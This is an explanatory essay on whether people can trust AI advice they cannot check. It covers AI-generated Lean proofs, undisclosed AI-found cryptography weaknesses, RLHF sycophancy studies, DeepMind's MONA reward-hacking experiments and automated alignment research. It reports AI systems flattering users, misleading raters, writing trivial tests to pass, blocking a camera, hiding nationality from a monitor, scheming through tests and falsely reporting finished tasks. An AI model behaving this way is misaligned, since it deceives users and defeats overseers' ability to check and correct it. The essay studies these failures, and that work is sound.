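OpenAI announced a more surprising result on the same day. For nearly 30 years, computer scientists had believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that certain puzzles will always take exponentially longer to solve as they get bigger. OpenAI's model disproved it. 爱范儿 reports that the company asked the scientist who had proposed the hypothesis to examine the disproof. He was a good choice because he knew the subject and had no obvious reason to want the disproof to be right.

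AI proved the Riemann hypothesis sooner than forecasters had expected. The proof was checked in a day, but people have barely begun to understand it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as Lean code alone, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code. Several independent checkers accepted it, including one Breitner had only just finished.

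The translation problem hardly arose, because Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. They also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original contained malicious code.

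The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and began a guide to the proof with help from three AI systems. His 265-page second draft, from November 22, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements but doesn't fully prove any of them, as Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will probably need years to explain the ideas to their own satisfaction.

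Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI, appeared online the same day. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Although people could read Masullo's proof, it was less trustworthy than the one nobody could read.

Reading the paper that accompanies a Lean proof may not help either. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean check may therefore provide no evidence that the written argument is sound, even if the theorem is true.

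Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, believes theorems that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority." For most people that's true. When Buzzard tried to compile an AI-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But anyone with such a machine can repeat the check. If the people who certified the Riemann proof had made a mistake, a stranger could have shown it, so the rest of us have good reason to believe them.

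### The cryptography warnings

In December 2026 the public had to rely on intermediaries whose work nobody outside could repeat. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On December 2, three US federal bodies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. But one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a separate notice that day. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

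Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies involved. They said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. Like the government, they urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards meant to resist quantum computers and based on different mathematics. Both companies brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

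A hospital or bank that received this advice could not examine the reasons for it. They may never learn much from the outcome either, because if everyone switches and no attack follows, outsiders won't know whether switching prevented one. The companies' AI systems had an impressive record in mathematics, which made the discovery believable but was no guide to how serious it was. To judge that, hospitals and banks had to rely on the word of people who had seen the evidence.

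Those people included the companies' own researchers and US government officials. Because the two companies found weaknesses separately, a simple mistake is less likely. The officials' warnings add strong evidence if government cryptographers worked through the mathematics themselves, but much weaker evidence if they relied on the companies' account. The joint statement doesn't say which they did, but it says the companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so the public was not hearing from two independent sources.

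The companies also said that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The public could not check this either, but could see that the government was urging people to adopt those standards and that both companies were hurrying to adopt them.

The public still did not know which algorithms were weak, how much easier an attack had become, or whether anyone else had found the same weaknesses. Bitcoin owners, for example, rely on a type of mathematics called elliptic curves to stop thieves from spending their money, and the joint statement didn't say whether this mathematics was affected. The price of bitcoin rose by about 3% after the statement and fell back the same afternoon.

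The companies might have been able to prove their discovery without revealing the method. Someone who can break a kind of encryption can decrypt a test message written by a stranger, who can easily confirm the result. But this demonstration would have shown attackers which algorithm to study. It would also have been impossible if the weakness is still too theoretical to use in an attack.

An organisation could reasonably follow the advice without settling any of this. Suppose switching early would cost a hospital an extra $200,000 and a serious breach would cost $20 million. Switching early is worth the money if it lowers the chance of a breach by more than one percentage point. The warning only had to be credible enough to justify a precaution that most organisations would have to take eventually. The same evidence would probably not have been enough if officials had told hospitals to disconnect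 from the internet.

### Why most advice has no certificate

A hospital can't use Lean to decide whether to switch, and a city can't use it to decide whether to build flood defences designed by an AI system. The AI might prove that its design has the lowest expected damage of any costing less than $500 million, and a checker could confirm every step of the proof. But to state that claim formally, somebody has to define damage and describe how floods behave.

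If the statement measures damage in dollars, the best design may protect expensive houses and let a poorer district flood, because the buildings there are worth less. A proof that this design is best would be another correct proof of the wrong statement. Mathematicians could compare Alpöge's theorem with a definition experts had already agreed on. The city has no agreed definition of a good flood defence, and its residents may disagree about what the definition should include.

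A proof also can't show that its assumptions about the world are true. If the design depends on 20 facts about things such as the soil, the pumps and the sea, and each has an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 54%, even if the proof is flawless. Friedman recalls Descartes's point that we know the world through our senses, which can deceive us, so we can't demand as much certainty about practical matters as about abstract ones.

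Certificates can still help with parts of a plan. A checker could verify that the software controlling the floodgates never opens two particular gates at once, which would leave engineers more time for the rest of the design. They would still have to find out whether the pumps will have power during a storm, and the residents would have to decide which streets to protect first.

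## Training AI on human approval

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. A proof checker accepts a correct proof however strange it looks, but human raters are less impartial. If they mark down true answers that surprise them, training will make such answers rarer, and users may never get the chance to judge them.

### How ratings change a model

This training usually relies on reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earned a high score, or reward. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A separate program, the preference model, learns to predict those choices and can then score any number of new answers. Finally, the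 language model answers many questions, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to give answers that score highly.

Suppose raters approve a true but surprising answer 30% of the time and a false but familiar one 60% of the time, and the preference model learns to score them 0.3 and 0.6. Before this training, the language model gives the true answer 80% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the training with a standard formula:

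new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score).

Here β is the strength of the training, and the symbol ∝ means that we still have to scale the results so that they add up to 100%. In the example, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Strength of training (β) | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | 47% | 53% |
| 10 | 17% | 83% |

The model may still contain everything it needs to give the true answer, but the false answer earned a higher score.

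Shapira and colleagues prove that weak training makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The size of the increase depends on how often the model gave the false answer before training. If it did so in 1 case in 1,000, training at strength 5 would raise that to only about 4 in 1,000.

Strong training can favour false answers even when raters prefer the truth on average. Suppose raters give every true answer a score of 0.5. Nine in ten false answers score 0.3, but the tenth is unusually persuasive and scores 1, so false answers average 0.37. If 10% of the model's answers are false at first, training at strength 1 lowers that share to 9%, but training at strength 10 raises it to 62%, because strong training shifts the model's output towards the highest-scoring answers. The same danger arises when an adviser searches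 hundreds of bad actions for one it can make a persuasive case for.

In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in score were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop false agreement from increasing. In the first example, this would keep the false answer at 20% but would not make the true answer more common than before training.

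### Why sources slant towards their audience

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models a similar problem in the news, where outlets want a reputation for accuracy but readers can't check most reports. Readers therefore judge an outlet partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. An outlet can seem more reliable by slanting its reports towards those beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets.

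In a simplified example, readers think there is an 80% chance that a new bridge is safe. They also think a newspaper is equally likely to be excellent, with information that is always right, or ordinary, with information that is right 90% of the time. They assume the newspaper reports whatever it finds.

The newspaper is in fact ordinary, and its reporter finds evidence that the bridge is unsafe. Given this evidence and the readers' starting belief, the bridge is 69% likely to be unsafe. But if the newspaper calls the bridge unsafe, the readers' confidence that the newspaper is excellent falls from 50% to 43%. If it calls the bridge safe, their confidence rises to 52%. A newspaper that cared only about its reputation would therefore call the bridge safe.

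The incentive changes if readers may later learn the truth, because a single error would prove that the newspaper is not excellent. In this example, honesty is better for the newspaper's reputation once readers have at least a 30% chance of finding out. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less bias when readers receive independent evidence or when independently owned outlets compete.

The honest chess adviser who considered withholding suspicious-looking moves faced the same incentive as the newspaper. An editor or an adviser might slant their reports knowingly, but training on ratings can produce a slant that nobody intended. This can happen whenever raters, like the newspaper's readers, find familiar claims more believable and cannot check whether claims are true.

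### Assistants that agree too much

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as telling users what they want to hear. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked.

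To find out whether ratings encouraged this behaviour, the researchers analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic collected for training. They used a language model to label each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

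The researchers then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the persuasive wrong answer 45% of the time. Human raters who could not look anything up also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

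These sycophantic answers were exceptionally persuasive because the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 attempts at each. The test therefore shows how raters might cope with sycophancy from a very capable model, not how often ordinary answers would fool them. It also suggests that raters are much more likely to approve a surprising truth when it comes with reasons they can follow.

Human ratings are only part of the cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which increased only some forms of sycophancy. Using the preference model to pick the best of several answers reduced some forms. Larger models may also be more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Perez and colleagues that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer.

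A newer study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), measured both how much a model agreed with people and how much people liked it. The researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions to create several versions of the same assistant. The "objective" version had to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. A sycophantic version had to put agreement first, even at the expense of accuracy, and another was sycophantic to a milder degree. The ordinary version had no special instructions.

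| Version | Agreed with users' stated views | Accuracy when a user kept pushing a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

In one study, 200 people discussed questions such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the ordinary one.

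Training on these ratings would therefore push the model away from its most accurate version. But the people in the discussions were debating opinions, so their ratings don't show that they would have disliked a factual correction. The researchers also changed the model's instructions rather than its training. They found no significant difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails.

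### More convincing without being more correct

A model can also earn approval by making its errors harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

People approved the models' work more often after training, by 6 to 9 percentage points for the story questions and 14 for the programs, but the work was hardly more correct. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try but failed harder ones.

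This became a well-known demonstration of how training on approval can go wrong, but part of it did not hold up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the training program cut the stories off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The preference model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check whether the answer was right.

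They repeated one version of the story experiment with the full text, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed most of the text but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as it had in their replication of the original experiment. The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the information because human raters often have limited information too.

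Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead people. Their result suggests that this incentive is much weaker when the rater can check the answers, which fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's prediction about readers with independent evidence.

People who rate an adviser with superhuman foresight are in much the same position as the preference model that wasn't given the story. They may lack the skill to recognise the facts that would settle the question, or those facts may lie in the future. Unlike the model given shortened stories, the adviser may have the right answer, but the raters can't reliably reward it for giving that answer.

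### Learning only what people can foresee

Rating is even harder when an AI system takes a series of actions, because early actions can change the evidence people use to judge later ones. Reward hacking means scoring well on a training signal through behaviour the designers did not want. Sycophancy is an example that needs only one answer, but Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind were more concerned about hacks that need several steps, each of which may look harmless.

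In January 2025, researchers proposed a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is meant to keep an AI system to strategies that human experts can understand. Ordinary reinforcement learning can lead a system beyond those strategies, as AlphaGo's move 37 showed. Scalable oversight aims instead to expand the range of strategies people can understand, through methods such as debate that help them judge AI work they could not judge unaided.

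Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system in state s to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the value function, the total reward the system can expect from the next state onwards. The system learns V from the rewards that actually followed its earlier actions. MONA replaces V with an overseer's approval, A:

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results.

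Suppose an AI system manages a shop's stock and orders 500 umbrellas in July. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the shop's October profits would help determine whether the system learns to repeat such orders. Under MONA, the manager rates the order in July, and October's profits affect only what the system learns about its October actions. The system can still learn to plan for autumn, but only through orders whose benefit the manager can recognize when they are placed.

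Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about how this changes the system's incentives, using a diagram with arrows from each action to everything it affects. Training gives the system an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that the training counts for that action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run from the July order through every later state and reward, including October's accounts. Under MONA, they reach only the immediate result, the immediate reward and the manager's approval, so the system has no incentive in July to prepare to falsify October's accounts.

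The AI could still gain by making the manager overrate the order in July, so MONA does not prevent sycophancy. The theorem also covers only the incentives that this training creates. A system might have learned to cheat during earlier training, or an action that people approved might happen to make cheating possible later.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in simple settings where they could recognise cheating. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. This rating counted one-tenth as much as the program's score.

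Suppose a set of ten thorough tests and a set of ten trivial ones each get a perfect rating, worth 0.1. The model's program then passes 60% of the thorough tests, for a total reward of 0.7, or 100% of the trivial ones, for a total of 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the program's score does not affect how the model learns to write tests. Both sets earn 0.1, so training does not favour the trivial ones.

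The results matched this reasoning. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was cheating heavily. When a problem asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned a lower score during training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests, even though both models had been trained with the same ratings. The researchers had told both models to act like bad programmers at the start so that they would have something to learn.

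The camera experiment used a 4-by-4 grid. An agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The designers wanted it to push in only one box, and the game ended when a camera detected a box going in. But the agent could use one box to block the camera and then push both boxes into the hole. This would earn 1.5 points even if it took all 50 allowed steps, while the intended behaviour earned less than 1.

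Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data that the DeepMind team released:

| Training method | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In another test, the DeepMind team started with an agent that always cheated and used MONA to train it to behave as intended. MONA therefore corrected cheating the agent had already learned, rather than only keeping it from discovering the trick.

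The approval in this experiment was unrealistically good. The researchers calculated it from a perfect player that pushed in only one box, so it favoured the intended behaviour at every step. A human overseer would have to estimate how useful each step was and would sometimes be wrong.

### When the approval is poor

Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval to imitate a less perceptive overseer. Agents that relied on this approval at every step did the task less consistently. The team could compensate by letting an agent learn from its own rewards a few steps ahead before relying on approval, but an agent that looked too far ahead learned to cheat by blocking the camera. Even with large errors, the researchers found a number of steps at which the agent did the task well without cheating.

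They could find this distance because they knew what cheating looked like. A developer who couldn't recognise cheating would have to guess how many steps it takes, and would do better to guess low.

Approval based on results caused a different problem in the third setting, where a model summarised loan applications and then decided from its summary alone whether to grant the loan. The researchers had rigged the data so that using the applicant's nationality improved the score, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, which the monitor missed.

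The researchers then had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used that decision's score as the approval. The hidden signals returned. The training still optimized only one step ahead, but the approval now rewarded anything that improved the result, including a signal that no person had noticed or would have wanted.

This finding limits how far overseers can safely rely on better forecasters. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could ask a research team or a prediction market how useful an action will be, which would let the system learn strategies the overseers could not have judged alone. But traders in such a market might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high score, and bid up the price, so the overseers would unknowingly reward the cheating.

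In practice, developers would probably train a program to imitate the overseer's approval, as they do with preference models. Heath tried this in the camera setting. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did as intended only 11.9% of the time. It usually did neither, and an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. These runs had at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath did most of them only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back, so it is still unclear whether MONA works when the approval comes from a trained program.

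### The cost of giving up surprises

MONA's main drawback is that a system will not learn a good strategy if its overseers can't recognize it as good. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way.

A system trained with MONA could still become better than its overseers. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each possible action, a perfectly trained system is theoretically guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert. It can do better by always choosing the best-rated action, which the expert may not manage. If the approval reflects how well a perfect player would do after each action, the system will play perfectly. How much performance is lost by using MONA therefore depends on how well the overseers can judge actions they would not have thought of themselves.

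Suppose a city trains an AI system to operate its floodgates. The system could learn one of three strategies, with these values to the city:

| Strategy | Engineers' estimate in advance | Measured result | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Surprising and good | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Surprising and bad: sends water where there are no gauges | 40 | 100 | −200 |

An AI trained with MONA will learn the familiar strategy. One trained with ordinary reinforcement learning will learn whichever surprising strategy it discovers, because both surprising strategies have better measured results than the familiar one. Compared with the familiar strategy, the good surprising strategy gains the city 20 and the bad one loses it 260. The familiar strategy is therefore better on average if more than about 1 in 14 of the surprising strategies are bad.

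The city can't easily find out what the share is, because the bad strategy has the best measured result. Unlike the score in Go, the city's measure is imperfect, so a baffling strategy with an excellent score may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the measure. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can't count on being able to tell which.

They also argue that catching bad strategies one at a time will eventually stop working. A system trained to avoid a monitor's penalties may learn to hide its behaviour instead of changing it, as the loan model did. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

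Even so, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm, so better monitoring was worth trying first. They saw MONA as a method for much more capable systems, or for cases in which even a few well-hidden failures would be unacceptable. This is a reasonable way to limit MONA's drawbacks, but it requires developers to recognise when their monitoring is no longer good enough, which is hard because the evidence would be the failures that the monitoring misses.

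An overseer could underrate fewer good actions if the system explained each action before the overseer rated it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves came to understand some that they would once have rejected, and engineers might raise their estimate of the good floodgate strategy from 40 to 80 once they saw how it worked. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations also make it easier for a system to win approval with a single misleading step. If a persuasive explanation raised the engineers' estimate of the bad strategy to 90, MONA would train the system to choose that strategy.

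MONA offers even less protection when an AI system gives a single piece of advice. With no later steps to separate from the first, the system simply learns from people's approval, so training still favors a familiar falsehood that raters approve 60% of the time over a surprising truth that they approve 30% of the time. Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed reducing sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of what would happen if someone followed the advice. Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer for raters to rely on their foresight alone and to address sycophancy by other means, such as scalable oversight, because their loan experiment showed how feedback from results can reward hidden cheating.

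How dangerous it is to train a system on results depends on how much the system can influence those results or the way people measure them. A system that forecasts tomorrow's rainfall can't make it rain or tamper with the rain gauges, so its developers can safely train it on what the gauges record. The training will reward it for correctly predicting a storm, even if every meteorologist thought the forecast absurd. A system that controls floodgates can change where the water goes, so it can earn an excellent score while flooding a street that has no gauge.

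## AI advice about whether AI is safe

Developers may come to rely on AI for advice about other AI systems, including whether a more powerful one is safe to deploy. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI may have to do much of the research on keeping AI systems aligned, because human researchers are slow and scarce and AI may soon speed up the development of more capable systems.

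*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) sketches how AI systems might help assess the safety of their successors. Researchers begin with a system that they have confirmed is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden objective. It helps them study its successor and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor isn't scheming either. If the estimated probability is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps assess the next system. With each generation, people do less of the research themselves. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of wrongly approving a scheming system, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 18%.

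A developer can't safely test advice about whether an AI system is safe by deploying the system and seeing how it behaves. If the system turned out to be misaligned and powerful enough to resist correction, the developer might not be able to undo the decision. Even a few months of good behaviour wouldn't prove the system was safe, because a scheming system could behave well until it no longer had to.

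Reviewers can check an AI adviser's reasons only if they understand them, and an argument about a system more capable than any person may depend on ideas that no reviewer knows. The adviser's track record is also limited evidence, because it covers few systems, all weaker than the one being assessed. An adviser that is wrong one time in ten would still have a 59% chance of assessing five generations in a row correctly.

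### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether the result is right, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to write down how they know. They worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which they define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Their argument doesn't depend on AI researchers sabotaging the work.

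A majority vote can correct reviewers' independent errors, but not systematic errors they all share. If 25 reviewers each have an independent 70% chance of judging a paper correctly, the majority will be right 98% of the time. But if they all judge the same 70% of papers correctly and make the same mistake about the other 30%, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, however many reviewers the developer hires.

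Whole fields have made such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give up the idea. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing the idea, and being wrong did no great harm in the meantime. A developer who is wrong about whether a powerful AI system is safe might not discover the mistake before the system does serious harm.

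Two hard-to-supervise tasks are especially important in a safety assessment. The first is judging how much test results reveal about situations where a powerful system could do serious harm. Researchers can't put the system in those situations to see what it does, so they study substitutes, for example by testing its honesty, examining its internal workings, or experimenting on a weaker model they have deliberately trained to misbehave. The second task is combining many such results into one estimate of the risk.

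### Why AI errors could escape reviewers

Human researchers also make mistakes on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to catch, partly because training on human feedback removes the errors that people notice. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in its research and reviewers catch 80 of them. If training then cuts the kinds they catch from 80 to 10 but doesn't affect the other 20, the work will look much better to reviewers even though just as many errors get past them.

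AI systems also make mistakes that a person would not think of. For example, a system might write a test for scheming and save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", with the name visible to the model being tested. This is easy to fix, but a reviewer might never think to look for it. Other clues that the model is being tested could be subtler, because language models can sometimes identify who or what wrote a text from details that people overlook.

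Some correct arguments may also rest on learned patterns that reviewers can't follow, as AlphaGo's judgement of a position did. AI systems can also produce far more research than people can, so reviewers will be under pressure to read it quickly. Much of that research may come from copies of one model, which share the same training and blind spots, while separate human teams would at least have had different teachers.

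These are arguments about what could happen. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether AI-written research contains more undetected errors than human research, and they acknowledge that many errors in current AI work are fairly easy to catch. They cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. Some strange mistakes may also become easier to catch with experience. For example, once reviewers know about the file name, a simple program can look for it. The effect of training is harder to correct because reviewers don't know which errors they are missing.

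### Ten sound results and one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every result in it is correct. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is scheming. AI researchers run ten tests, and the system passes them all. A system that isn't scheming would always pass, while a scheming one would pass any given test 55% of the time. Ten papers, one for each test, report these figures correctly.

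If the tests were independent, a scheming system would pass all ten 0.25% of the time (0.55^10). By Bayes' rule, the chance that this system is scheming would fall from 20% to 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,600.

But suppose all ten tests rely on the assumption that the system can't tell a test from real use, and this assumption has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, a scheming system has an independent 50% chance of passing each test. If it is false, a scheming system recognises every test and passes them all. Its chance of passing any single test is still 55% (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100%), so none of the ten papers contains an error. But its chance of passing all ten is 10.1%, and the chance that a system that passes all ten is scheming is 2.5%, or about 1 in 41.

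| Tests passed | Chance of scheming, treating the tests as independent | Chance of scheming, allowing for the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 2.4% |

A developer who had decided to deploy the system only if the risk was below 0.1% would deploy it on the basis of the first calculation, although the real risk was about 40 times as high as calculated. Ten more tests of the same kind would hardly change the real risk. One test that did not depend on the assumption would cut it to about 1.2%, if a scheming system would pass that test half the time.

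We know what the tests in this example have in common, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about connections that nobody has noticed. They imagine ten papers that all rely on the same, possibly wrong, theory of how AI systems behave. Papers can also share a method, training data or the biases of their human reviewers. A new ability can create a connection too. If a system learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

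A developer could ask an AI system to pick a few decisive papers, so that people had less evidence to combine, but would then have to trust the system's choice. Engineers who assess the safety of other technologies sometimes draw networks of probabilities that show which pieces of evidence depend on each other. These networks would help, but only with the connections somebody thought to include. AI debate doesn't yet solve the problem either, because it was designed for claims that follow logically from simpler ones.

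### The case for trying anyway

Carlsmith thinks "we have a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He wrote a year before Bowkis and colleagues but addressed much of the same difficulty. He aims for an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which people could then use to work on more powerful systems. Reviewers would therefore not have to start with superhuman arguments.

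Carlsmith also argues that people can evaluate much of alignment research as they evaluate biology or physics. In empirical work, such as the experiments on MONA, a wrong hypothesis makes predictions that fail, and researchers can repeat experiments on AI models quickly. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it, as they do in philosophy, and they often still disagree. He proposes automating the empirical work first. Developers could then use the automated research to run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging conceptual work.

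This is a good reason to expect useful research from AI, but deciding whether to deploy a system takes more than research. Carlsmith concedes that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, since someone has to turn varied evidence into an estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do this for the first expert-level systems without much AI help. Bowkis and colleagues point out that judgement is also needed earlier, because an AI system that searches another model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Carlsmith's plan is most convincing for the next few systems, which will probably resemble ones that people have already studied, and becomes less convincing as AI moves further beyond them.

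Carlsmith adds that people rarely judge work by its content alone. A detective may believe Bob's detailed, consistent alibi partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to make it up. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Developers can likewise study an AI researcher's training and behavior, and trust its work more if they have good evidence that it isn't trying to mislead them. That would help against sabotage, but an honest AI researcher could still overlook the assumption that its ten tests share.

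Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, gave a simpler reason for optimism in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*: judging something is often easier than producing it. He claimed that this holds for academic research, including alignment research. It is plainly true of many mathematical proofs. But encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, a counterexample raised in the discussion at his talk.

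A flawed safety assessment may be more like the encrypted message. Researchers could easily write ten papers that share a hidden assumption, and finding that assumption might take an idea nobody has had yet. Even if judging an assessment is easier than producing one, it could still be too hard, as judging a grandmaster's quiet move would be for a novice.

In *Alignment is not solved*, a post on his blog, Leike reported that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although it had focused its scalable oversight work on them for much of 2025. He did not think this was necessarily an obstacle to automating alignment research.

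### Building a record on known answers

Carlsmith and, separately, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI researchers, and the people who review them, on problems with known answers. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reach those results with the model's help, and string theorists would check whether they had succeeded. If the physicists often accepted wrong answers, that would be a reason to be wary of relying on AI in a subject where no experts can check the answers.

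To measure what reviewers miss, Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which one team uses AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, also using AI, tries to find them. They also suggest testing whether AI systems can predict events that tend to happen together, because a system that treats linked events as independent will probably make the same mistake with linked papers.

These tests would be valuable mainly because an AI system could fail them before anyone relied on it. Passing is weaker evidence, because the tests include only errors that somebody knew how to plant. Suppose reviewers find 95 of 100 planted errors, but errors of these kinds make up only 80% of the serious errors in real research, and reviewers find none of the rest. They would then catch 76% of serious errors while believing they caught 95%.

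The answers also have to come from problems that people have already solved. Carlsmith suggests training a model on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still check. If it does well, that is some reason to trust it on problems they can't check. But nobody can directly confirm that it does well on those too, and a scheming system might deliberately do well on the problems it expects people to check.

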